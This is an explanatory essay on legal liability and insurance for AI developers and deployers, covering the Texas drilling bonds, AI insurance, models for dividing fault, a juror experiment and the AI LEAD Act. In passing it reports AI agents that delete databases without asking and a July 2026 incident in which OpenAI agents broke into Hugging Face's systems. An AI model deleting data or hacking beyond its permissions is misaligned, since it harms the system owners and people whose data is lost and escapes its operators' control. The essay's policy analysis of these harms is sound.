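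The insurer Chubb (2017) counted about 23 states that generally allow insurance for punitive damages and three that appear to forbid it (Ohio, Utah and West Virginia). The rest varied. The broker Newfront, in *Navigating Punitive Damages*, counts 26 states that allow it and another eight that allow it only for liability for someone else's conduct. Cover is harder to get than these counts suggest, because most American economic activity takes place in states that restrict it or haven't settled the question, according to Chubb's *A Deeper Dive into United States Punitive Damages*.

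The difference matters most to a firm that has assets and full cover at a flat premium. Suppose courts add $2 million in punitive damages after half of a reckless owner's failures, and the state forbids insuring against those damages. Skipping the precautions would cost the reckless owner's firm an average of $30,000 a year that no insurer will pay, so it is better off spending the $20,000 on precautions. A careless owner's firm has no financial reason to take care, because all its liability is insured. This deters the reckless owner more strongly, as the law intends, but it also gives owners more to gain from staying ignorant of the risks.

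Settlements make it even harder to separate punitive damages from compensatory ones. Mia Finsness, an underwriter at the insurer Markel, estimates that at least 95% of American civil cases settle, and explains that the parties rarely specify how much of the money is punitive. In 2014 a Walmart truck hit a vehicle carrying the comedian Tracy Morgan. Walmart settled for more than $90 million, according to court documents, and its insurers refused to reimburse it, arguing that it had overpaid to avoid a punitive award that its policies didn't cover. That dispute also settled, so no court decided whether the insurers were right.

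A deployer who was merely very careless could occasionally have to pay damages that insurance doesn't cover. Finsness notes that extremely negligent conduct can be enough for punitive damages in West Virginia, one of the three states on Chubb's list. In Maryland, even a reckless deployer would not owe punitive damages, because the plaintiff has to prove an intention to injure, fraud or an evil motive.

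### Texas drillers and American drivers

Two large natural experiments have tested what happens when a government makes people arrange cover, and they seem to disagree.

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to post a bond when they renewed their annual licences between March 2002 and February 2003. The bond was another company's promise to pay for environmental damage if the producer didn't. The price of a bond depended on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small producers did much less environmental damage afterwards, and that most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better records.

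According to Boomhower's online appendix, about 10% of producers would normally have left the industry in a year, and the law raised that by five to seven percentage points. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left in the year the law took effect, compared with 7% of the largest fifth.

| Outcome in Texas | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Wells that departing firms abandoned, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down 25% |
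| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 51% to 69% |
| Small firms' oil and gas output | Down about 5% |

The lower estimate for blowouts comes from a comparison with Louisiana, which had no such law. Boomhower had only statewide figures for blowouts, which don't show which firms improved. The evidence on abandoned wells is more convincing, because the improvement was concentrated among small firms, which had been the most likely to leave the state to pay. Some of the overall improvement came from bad operators leaving. According to the American Economic Association, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market.

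Car insurance looks much less encouraging. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers American states from 1970 to 1998, when most of them made liability insurance compulsory. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each one-point fall in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%, presumably because newly insured drivers took less care. They also estimate that no-fault schemes raised deaths by about 6%.

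The 2% figure is uncertain. Cohen and Dehejia estimated it by using compulsory insurance laws to isolate changes in the number of insured drivers. When they tested directly whether deaths rose after states passed the laws, the results depended on the method. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more cautious because they were now breaking the law, which would hide some of the harm. They also mention an earlier study that found no significant effect. But *On the Road Again*, which covers 1982 to 2006, links higher compulsory minimums to more deaths, which gives the moral hazard explanation some independent support.

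One reason the drillers improved while the drivers got worse is that a bond leaves the loss with the person who caused it. In *Testimony of Douglas R. Emerick* (2025), a witness for New Mexico's oil and gas industry points out that a company that pays out on a bond seeks its money back from the producer. The company expects to lose nothing overall, so before issuing the bond it examines the producer's accounts and may demand collateral. A car insurer normally bears the loss itself. It also can't see most of what a driver does, such as glancing at a map at 60 miles an hour, whereas inspectors had been recording drillers' violations for years.

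Enforcement also differed. A Texas producer needed the bond to renew its licence, but millions of Americans drove without insurance. States that checked for insurance when people registered their cars cut the uninsured share by a further 1.7 percentage points. AI deployers are more like the drivers, since most need no licence and nobody has a list of them. A legislature could instead forbid businesses from giving an agent access to other people's records unless its deployer showed proof of cover, which would leave much of the checking to those businesses.

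Copying the Texas bond exactly could shut out careful small firms. Suppose the small firm couldn't find anyone to issue a bond and had to deposit $1 million in cash. If raising that money cost 10% a year, the firm would pay $100,000 a year to keep a job that earns $60,000. Shutting out some firms may be worthwhile, and Boomhower thinks part of the lost Texas production may have cost society more than it was worth. But the small firm's original job is worth doing when the firm takes care, and insurance that rewarded its precautions would let it continue.

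### The market for AI cover in 2026

Many American businesses already have some insurance for AI through policies that don't mention it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call this "silent" cover, because the policies pay for certain kinds of harm whatever the cause. If a warehouse robot running on AI injures a visitor, a general liability policy that covers bodily injury may pay. It is less likely to cover a leaked customer list, which is neither bodily injury nor ordinary property damage. Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, sees gaps in existing cover for the mental and emotional injuries that conversations with AI can cause, while courts are becoming more willing to hear such claims.

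Some insurers are trying to remove the silent cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also describes insurers moving away from covering AI, and predicts that this will slow AI adoption for a while. A small firm whose policy contains such an exclusion may be uninsured for its agent without realising it, so it should check the wording when it renews.

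Policies that expressly cover AI exist, but Abraham and Sharkey describe them as "tiny bits" of insurance. They expect growth, because cyber insurance began the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about the size of the market, but a larger market won't necessarily make deployers more careful, and cyber insurance is a mixed precedent. The Washington think tank CSIS says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' precautions.

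CSIS finds the same weakness in AI insurance. Insurers can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether the controls it describes exist. So they can't charge careless customers more, and they risk attracting the customers most likely to have a failure (adverse selection). In the running example, such an insurer would have to charge the flat premium.

Inspection would solve only part of this, because the insurer also has to know how much each precaution reduces the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* points out that underwriters, who assess risks and set prices, normally rely on a stable record of past losses, and AI has none. Suppose an underwriter thinks the small firm's precautions would reduce the chance of failure from 3% to 2.5%, when they would actually reduce it to 1%. The underwriter would offer a $10,000 discount, and the firm would sensibly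 refuse to spend $20,000 on the precautions.

A few precautions are easier to judge. Tech Policy Press credits cyber insurers with helping to spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An insurer can check for that in minutes, and could just as easily check whether an agent's access token allows deletion and whether the client has a separate backup. These checks would have caught the main problems at PocketOS. It would be much harder to judge whether an employee reviews the agent's changes carefully or just clicks "approve".

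### Insurers as regulators

Some scholars want insurers to do more of the work of safety regulators. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes for Regulation* condenses an article by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. It argues that regulating people well takes information, and that officials generally have no advantage in getting it and aren't paid for good results. Insurers, by contrast, lose money when they misjudge a risk.

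Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurance makes firms more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) draws on their work for examples of insurers that failed to control moral hazard, undercharged for risk to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. An insurer that advised the small firm to stop writing down near misses might reduce claims while making failures more likely. We also have to compare what happens with insurance to what would have happened without it. If a firm with $2 million stops taking precautions because it is insured, and its insurer then makes it resume them, the public is no safer than if the firm had never been insured.

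That objection is strongest for firms that could have paid for their own failures. The firm with $300,000 already wasn't taking precautions, so an insurer that insists on them does make other people safer. Trout's framework leads to a similar conclusion. Its first step is to check whether something such as a lack of assets was already making firms careless, and its second is to check whether insurers can correct it.

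Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He doesn't recommend insurance for everything, and he expects insurers to improve safety most for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, and much less for small risks and defective products, where market pressure already helps. For the most advanced AI, he proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, provided by one specialist insurer to a few large developers. The market for insuring thousands of small deployers with $2 million risks is very different. Competing insurers would have little time to study each deployer, and any insurer that demanded expensive precautions could lose customers to a rival that didn't.

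### Paying twice for the same injury

Insurance also affects the choice between negligence and strict liability. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) challenges the common view that companies distributing AI should be strictly liable because victims will rarely be able to prove negligence. Geistfeld is the reporter (lead drafter) of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so courts may eventually hear a version of this argument.

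He objects that many injured people already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. A company's liability insurer would then pay for losses that another insurer already covers. Customers pay for this duplication through higher prices, so strict liability could leave them worse off even if it made AI safer.

Suppose 1,000 people use an AI exercise coach, and each year its advice injures one of them. Treatment costs $50,000, which health insurance covers. Strict liability prevents one in five of these injuries. For the rest, the company's insurer pays an average of $40,000 a year in compensation and another $40,000 in legal and other costs, which adds $80 a year to each user's price. On average, each user gets back $40 for bills that a health insurer has already paid, and saves $10 through avoided treatment. That leaves each user $30 a year worse off, unless avoiding a one-in-5,000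 chance of being hurt is worth at least that much to them.

The result depends on the invented figures, especially the legal costs and the number of injuries prevented. Health insurers can often recover what they paid from an injured person's award, which reduces the duplication but adds legal work. Still, Geistfeld identifies a real cost that the usual comparison of the two rules leaves out.

The argument applies less well to the small firm. If its client has insurance against losing data, some of the cover would be duplicated. But people whose details leak from the client's records probably have no policy that pays for the consequences, and they don't pay the firm's prices. Negligence by a deployer isn't always hard to prove, either. A lawyer can easily show that the firm gave an agent permission to delete a database, even if nobody can explain why the agent did it.

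## Dividing liability between model developers and deployers

If the small firm's agent wipes a client's database, the client could blame the firm for letting the agent delete records, or the developer for training a model that deletes them without confirmation. Both owe a duty of reasonable care, so a court may have to decide how much each should pay.

Economists usually start by asking who could have reduced the risk most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Sometimes the developer and the deployer can each remove a different part of the risk, so both need a reason to act.

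Suppose the developer could train its model to ask before deleting anything. This would cost $1 million a year, or $1,000 for each of 1,000 similar deployers. The table shows the yearly figures for the small firm's agent.

| Who takes precautions | Chance of a $2 million failure | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3% | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Developer only | 2% | $40,000 | $1,000 | $41,000 |
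| Firm only | 1% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Both | 0.5% | $10,000 | $21,000 | $31,000 |

The developer's precaution is much cheaper, but the total cost is lowest if both act. Suppose the firm pays a share s of every loss and the developer pays the rest. Once the developer has acted, the firm's precautions save it s × $30,000, so it will spend the $20,000 only if s is above two thirds. Once the firm has acted, the developer saves (1 − s) × $10,000 by spending $1,000, so it will do so only if s is below 90%. Any share between two thirds and 90% makes both act, which leaves a court some room for error.

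Splitting the loss between developer and deployer slightly weakens each one's incentive to take care, as it does for aircraft makers and pilots. A firm that bears 80% of the loss would skip an extra $9,000 precaution that prevented $10,000 of harm, because the precaution would save it only $8,000.

Making the firm pay for all the damage could also work, if firms could tell which models require confirmation before deleting. A firm that took its own precautions would pay up to $10,000 a year more for such a model, so the developer would be willing to spend $1,000 to earn that. If firms can't tell, they won't pay extra, and the developer has no financial reason to improve the model.

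### What contracts can settle

Developers and deployers can also divide the risk by contract, for example through an indemnity, in which one promises to cover the other's liability. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) suggests that such a promise can attract customers and commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, since it would have to pay for any that occurred.

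*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) would leave the split between a developer and a separate deployer mostly to contract law, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. Microsoft and OpenAI can, but a two-person firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. Those terms don't bind the people whose details are in the client's records, who can still sue either company. And if the firm has only $300,000, its promise to reimburse the developer for a $2 million award is mostly worthless.

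De Chiara and colleagues add that product liability laws often forbid companies from contracting out of their liability. A contract that rewards a deployer for checking the AI's work also needs a way to prove that the deployer did so.

The developer and deployers of an open-weight model may never negotiate over liability. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) describes how software licences disclaim most liability, and cites earlier research showing that maintainers of free software don't know where others are using it. The developer of an open-weight model has the same problem, so it can't charge riskier deployers more or check their precautions. Its licence could require deployers to indemnify it, but it would have to find them to enforce that term.

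### When deployers can't see how accurate a model is

In a paper first circulated in 2025, De Chiara and colleagues modeled mathematically what happens when only the developer knows how much it has invested in accuracy. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one worth V. With probability q, the risky option goes wrong, harming somebody else by H and damaging the expert's reputation by d. H is larger than V.

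Before choosing, the expert can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The AI is reliable with probability p. Otherwise it hallucinates, meaning that it gives a confident answer with no sound basis, and the answer is no better than a coin toss. The recommendation is therefore right with probability

(1 + p) / 2.

Everyone knows the baseline accuracy of existing technology. The developer can secretly invest in raising accuracy, p, above that baseline, and then sets a price. The expert can pay k to check the recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.

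An expert who is liable for the harm decides correctly when to check and when to take the risk. But the developer then invests nothing in improving the AI, because the expert can't see an improvement and won't pay for it, and the developer isn't liable for the harm. A liable developer does invest, but the expert may stop checking. An expert with a lot of reputation to lose may instead check too much or avoid the AI altogether. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it gets the expert to check.

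In one example, they set V at 4, H at 20, d at 4 and q at 0.3, and assume a check that costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Their equations then imply the following.

| How often the baseline AI is right | What a liable expert does | Better party to hold liable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | Doesn't use the AI | Makes no difference |
| 57% to 83% | Uses it and checks | Expert |
| 83% to 95% | Uses it and checks | Developer |
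| Above 95% | Uses it without checking | Developer |

At 83%, a liable developer would invest enough to make the AI right about 88% of the time, which is worth as much as the expert's checks. The percentages depend on invented numbers, but the general result is that liability should move towards the developer as the technology improves.

One compromise makes the expert liable only for skipping the check, and the developer liable otherwise. In the model, experts then check more than is worthwhile. Once the AI is so accurate that nobody checks, the developer never pays and stops investing. Courts would also struggle to tell whether a doctor had really reviewed an answer. They could more easily tell whether a firm had removed an agent's power to delete records, so the compromise looks more practical for agents than for advice.

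The model assumes that the developer charges for its AI and that both sides can pay for the harm. A liable developer can therefore keep reckless experts away by charging more than they will pay. A developer that offers its AI as a free download can't do this. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the best rule would change if either side couldn't pay. In the running example, the firm's own precautions remove two thirds of the risk, which supports putting much of the liability on the firm if it can pay.

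### Deployers who trust the model too much

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, assume instead that users have some idea of how accurate the AI is. If users judge its accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make them fully liable. They will then pay more for a more accurate AI, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive to improve it, and they will put the right amount of effort into their own judgment.

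The result can change when users overrate the AI. Suppose a new version is right 95% of the time instead of 90%, but users think the rate has risen from 97% to 98%. They will pay for only a fifth of the real improvement, so the manufacturer will invest too little. Users will also put too little effort into their own judgment. Shifting some liability to the manufacturer can help, but it also gives users less reason to be careful. Obidzinski and Oytana find that the net effect could be positive or negative.

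The two models lead to different best rules largely because they rest on different assumptions about what users can see. De Chiara and colleagues find that if everyone could observe the AI's accuracy, making the expert liable would lead to the right investment and the right amount of checking. Independent tests of how often each AI model deletes things without asking would therefore strengthen the case for holding deployers liable, and might also correct some of the overconfidence.

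Neither model covers a deployer with only $300,000 to pay for a $2 million failure. Both papers cite a 2005 study by Hay and Spier, who found that when users can't pay for all the harm they do, it may be best to make the manufacturer pay the shortfall. In this example, the developer would owe the remaining $1.7 million.

### Who pays when one defendant has no money

American courts already have a rule for this problem, joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any defendant who was at fault. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury puts 10% of the fault on the victim, 20% on an AI company and 70% on a user who has no money. The victim's own fault reduces the award to $90,000, and under this rule the AI company has to pay all of it. The company can then seek contribution from the user, but it won't recover anything.

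Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, so the AI company owes $20,000 and the victim never recovers the other $70,000. Some states compromise by making a defendant pay the full award only if it bears most of the fault. The AI company would still owe $20,000 under that rule, but it would owe the full award if it bore 51% of the fault.

### Jurors who blame the AI

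These rules all depend on how juries divide fault, and jurors may want to assign some to the AI itself. An AI system can't be a defendant or pay damages, so its share has to go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that share goes by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in an online experiment. Each participant judged two of four fictional cases, and in every case one company had both built the AI and made it available.

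In the case most like the running example, a shop owner and a restaurant owner share a server. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old files, most of which belong to the shop. The shop owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, loses $100,000.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed a reading check in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again. Three participants had each first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Each reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

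| What the participant did | Victim | AI company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

With a $100,000 loss, the third participant's victim could collect at most $75,000, compared with $90,000 from the first participant.

Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the individual verdicts that passed the check. In 71 of those (73%), some of the AI's blame moved to the victim, the user or both. But that figure includes proportional increases in their blame, and counting those as shifts makes sense only if the company ought to absorb all of the AI's blame. The increase was more than proportional in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), or about one in fifteen of all the verdicts in the study. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without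 any other change, so some participants may have changed their minds for unrelated reasons.

In the last stage, Nguyen and colleagues explained how the law would turn percentages into money. Some participants learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts changed enough to cross the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 where participants had learned only about proportional rules. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly the 51% needed to make it pay in full. The participant justified this by assuming that the company had led the user to think the data would be safe, although this was not in the case description.

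Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability when two or more people or companies deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause the same indivisible harm. They point out that Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for some kinds of pollution. The rule would help victims when jurors shift the AI's blame to a user with no money, but not when they shift it to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the rule could burden small companies and slow innovation.

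Real juries might behave differently. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and extensive experience with online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. Those who finished read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, whereas jurors hear lawyers and witnesses and have to persuade one another.

Joint and several liability would do more for compensation than for deterrence. The firm with $300,000 already loses everything it has in a failure, so the rule wouldn't make it more careful. The rule would shift the shortfall to any developer that a jury found even slightly careless, and developers might respond by dropping small customers, as DuPont dropped implant makers. Childbirth complications also fell after states restricted joint and several liability, which counts against the rule. However, the rule would give a wealthy hospital a reason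 to choose its supplier carefully, because the hospital might have to pay for a bankrupt developer's mistakes.

### Whether free models should escape liability

Giving a model to the public can do a great deal of good, but it doesn't remove the reasons for requiring care. Developers of open-weight models might argue that they shouldn't pay at all because they give their work away. Choi (2026) replies in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that this argument relies on a discredited theory that charities should be immune from lawsuits.

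Choi argued this at greater length in the earlier article, which compares free software with donated food and blood. Under traditional American tort law, a donor's charitable motive was no defence. Legislatures later gave such donors some protection, but generally kept them liable for negligence or gross negligence. Choi suggests a similar compromise for free software, with an exception for purely academic publication, and thinks the same principles extend to open-weight models. Sites that host code would also have duties, so that victims could trace where bad code came from.

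Choi's example of the danger also shows that liability can sometimes achieve little. XZ Utils is a free compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, and one unpaid volunteer maintained it. Strangers spent years winning trust and pressing the volunteer to hand over control, then hid a back door in an update in February 2024. Another volunteer noticed it by chance before the update spread widely. If the back door had done serious damage, victims who sued the original maintainer would have recovered almost nothing. But training a capable AI model from scratch costs far more than a hobbyist can usually afford, so its developer is more likely to have money, as well as staff who can test the model.

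The main worry is that liability would stop developers from sharing their models. Suppose 10,000 firms each gain $5,000 a year from a free model, and its developer expects to pay $1,000 a year in damages for each firm. The developer would expect to owe $10 million a year, with no revenue to cover it, so it might withhold the model. The firms would then lose $50 million a year. A gross negligence standard greatly reduces this danger, because a developer that had tested its model sensibly before release would owe nothing.

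AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that courts might look to industry customs, which come mostly from developers of closed models. If a court treated monitoring customers as part of reasonable care, no open-weight developer could meet the standard. A fairer standard would cover only what a developer can do before release, such as testing the model and publishing its known flaws.

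In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) proposes holding open and proprietary systems to the same standards, with a narrow exemption for non-commercial research. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to sorting AI into "open" and "closed", since a developer can release some components of a system and keep others private. Whether the developer published its test results along with the model matters for liability, because a deployer can use those results to decide what to restrict.

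### What a careless deployer's share should depend on

Suppose neither the developer nor the small firm took its precautions, so the chance of failure was 3% instead of 0.5%. The firm's precautions would have reduced the risk by 1.5 to 2 percentage points and the developer's by 0.5 to 1, depending on whether the other had also taken precautions. Dividing the loss in proportion to the midpoints of these ranges, 1.75 and 0.75, assigns 70% to the firm and 30% to the developer. This split is within the limits that lead both to take precautions.

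A court will rarely have such figures, but it can ask the same question about each precaution. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the best liability rule will vary with the use of AI and the type of harm. A lawyer can look up a citation that a chatbot has invented, so the lawyer should bear most of the loss from filing it. But if a model memorises a confidential document during training and later reveals it to strangers, a deployer that had no part in the training could hardly have prevented the leak.

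A deployer that changed the model should also bear a larger share. If its fine-tuning stopped the agent from asking before it deleted files, the developer's precaution would not have prevented the harm. The developer should still pay something if it knew that ordinary fine-tuning had this effect and told nobody. Wu likewise argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that a provider shouldn't automatically escape liability when a user's conduct directly caused the harm.

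A careless deployer and a reckless one should bear the same share of the compensation, because a deployer's state of mind doesn't change how much harm the precautions would have prevented. A warning from the developer still matters, because it makes precautions easier to take. If a developer sends every deployer clear instructions for switching off deletion, a deployer who never opens them should bear more of the loss than one whose developer gave none.

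## Testing laws and bills on careless deployers

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. At the Senate hearing that followed in September, Republican senator Josh Hawley pushed for strict liability for developers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The White House also supports liability, but prefers to use existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

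Neither position settles what a business owes when it uses somebody else's model badly. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers it unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they tell models to do. The Hugging Face break-in does little to answer that question, because OpenAI was running its own agents and so was both developer and deployer.

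### What a deployer must do to be liable under the AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people harmed by AI sue in federal court. Section 101 would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. It would also make them strictly liable if the product was unreasonably dangerous when they sold or distributed it. Harm includes financial and reputational injury, so people whose details leaked could have a claim that ordinary negligence law often denies them.

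Deployers get much gentler treatment. Under section 102, a deployer is liable as a developer only if it makes a "substantial modification" to the product or intentionally misuses it. A firm that leaves an unrestricted access token where its agent can read it has done neither. If a solvent developer is also before the court, the judge must dismiss any deployer that requests it and isn't liable under section 102.

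This protects many reckless deployers as well as careless ones. Suppose the owner in the running example bought a finished agent, used it as intended and ignored the engineer's warning. The owner was reckless but didn't modify or misuse the agent, so the client would have no federal claim based on the owner's conduct.

### Whether permitted fine-tuning counts

A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the product's purpose, use, function or design. Fine-tuning that the licence permits is authorised, so it does not count. The company that trains a model on leases would therefore be safe under section 102, even if the training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

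The same condition could also protect people who deserve it less. Some open-weight licences permit almost any change. Where a licence forbids removing a model's safeguards, a deployer that removes them could argue that the developer must have anticipated it, since the practice is well known in the field. That argument gets stronger as a dangerous change becomes more common. A plaintiff would then have to show intentional misuse.

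But a plaintiff could also argue that the small firm is itself a developer because it did the fine-tuning, so section 102 doesn't matter. Under the bill's definitions, a developer includes anyone who "designs" or "codes" an AI system, and design includes fine-tuning. The firm also chose the agent's tools and permissions, and the bill defines an AI system broadly enough for the whole agent to count as a product that the firm designed.

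The firm would reply that this reading makes section 102 almost pointless, because nearly everyone who modifies a model would already be a developer. That is a good answer for a company that lightly adjusts someone else's finished product, but less convincing for one that builds its own agent around a downloaded model. So permitted fine-tuning is clearly not a substantial modification, but it might still make the fine-tuner a developer.

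If the firm is only a deployer, the client can recover nothing for its carelessness through the federal claim. If the firm is a developer, the client can sue over careless design and could recover $2 million by showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. An obvious alternative was to switch off the agent's power to delete records, which would have cost $500. The firm could still object that the bill judges a design at the time of "sale or distribution", and that it only used the agent on the client's behalf and never sold or distributed it.

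Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by making fine-tuners liable when they fail to take reasonable care over the risks their changes add, whether or not the developer permitted those changes.

### Standing in for a foreign developer

Under Section 302, if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, even a careful deployer "may be held liable to the same extent" as the developer would have been.

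Suppose the small firm takes its $20,000 precautions but uses an open-weight model from a foreign developer that no American court can reach. It still has a 1% chance each year of a $2 million failure. If half of those failures result from defects for which the developer would have been liable, the firm expects to pay $10,000 a year for the developer's defects. A solvent American developer would pay for those failures itself, so the firm should be willing to spend up to $10,000 a year more on that developer's model.

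That would give deployers a reason to ask who made a model and whether the maker can pay. The reason would be weaker for a firm with only $300,000, which would expect to pay $1,500 a year and leave its victims with most of the loss. The bill lets a deployer recover from the developer what it paid, but this right is worth least when the deployer needs it, because the developer is then bankrupt or out of reach.

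Foreign developers would also have to name an agent living in the United States to receive legal papers before making a product available there. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary of the bill, those that fail to are barred from deploying any AI system in the country. This would make some developers easier to sue, but the agent doesn't need to have any money, and a ban wouldn't remove copies that American firms have already downloaded.

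If a deployer can't pay, nobody else has to pay in its place. When the developer is also at fault, the bill makes each party "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused, which combines two different rules. Suppose a court assigns 30% of a $2 million loss to the developer and 70% to a deployer that has only $300,000. If "jointly and severally" has its usual meaning, the developer covers the shortfall and the client recovers everything. If "portion" limits what each party owes, the developer pays $600,000 and the client recovers only $900,000.

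### What state negligence law would still cover

The AI LEAD Act overrides state law only where the two conflict, and lets states keep stronger protections. A client could therefore probably still sue a careless firm for negligence under state law, even after a judge dismissed the firm from the federal claim, because that ruling would cover only liability under the Act. The firm might argue that a state claim conflicts with the protection Congress gave deployers, but nothing in section 102 excuses deployers from the ordinary duty of care.

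State law would also keep the main difference between careless and reckless deployers, since many states would still allow punitive damages for recklessness. But victims would still face the usual limits on negligence claims for purely financial losses. The person whose details leaked could have a better claim against a careful developer whose model was defective than against the careless firm that leaked the details.

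The bill's findings mention that unpredictable liability harms small businesses, which may help explain why the bill treats deployers leniently. Section 302 protects small firms poorly from this harm, because they can't easily predict whether a foreign developer will be solvent in three years. In its one-page case for the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee argues that liability would make companies treat safety as a priority instead of as secondary to a quick release. The Center for Humane Technology supports the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, arguing that accountability belongs "on the AI companies themselves".

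Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, warns that the bill would set back American AI. It also points to two lawsuits over teenagers who took their own lives after forming relationships with chatbots, which could establish, without a new statute, whether AI companies owe a duty of care. Both suits involve companies that built their own chatbots, so they may not do much to clarify the duty of a deployer that uses someone else's.

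The Act would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, including those over earlier conduct. This could help people who have already been harmed, but it can't deter carelessness that has already happened. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so if the bill were reintroduced, another senator would have to replace him as a sponsor.

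### Reckless operators and careless developers

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a narrower bill on 1 October 2026. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main federal law against hacking. Stanciuc notes that the existing law requires proof of intent. Intent is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to.

Reports describe a recklessness standard for operators (deployers). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes liability for "reckless deployment". A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes operators as liable if they know their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage.

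Those two descriptions could lead to different verdicts. An owner who hears that an agent has a 3% chance of breaking into someone's system, and runs it anyway, doesn't know that it will break in. That owner would not be liable if the bill requires knowledge that damage will follow, but would be if it requires only that the owner knowingly ran the agent and disregarded a serious risk. Roll Call's wording and the senators' stated aims fit the second reading better, but a court would go by the statute's exact words.

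The reports disagree more sharply about developers. Roll Call describes liability for "reckless design". But 葉 reports that developers would be liable for failing to adopt reasonable safeguards if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Stanciuc similarly describes liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. The bill is more likely to use that standard, because Roll Call was describing Hawley's plans early on the day of the announcement and the other two reports came afterwards. Either version is more lenient on developers than the strict liability Krishnan describes Hawley as seeking at the hearing.

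There is a reasonable economic case for the split. A developer can test a model for hacking ability once for everyone who will use it. If 100,000 operators each bought a $5,000 test, they would spend $500 million in total. A developer that spent $2 million on tests and limits would pay $20 per operator. A developer that is liable for what it should have known also gains nothing by avoiding the test. And because the bill allows prison sentences as well as damages, requiring recklessness would keep inattentive hobbyists out of jail.

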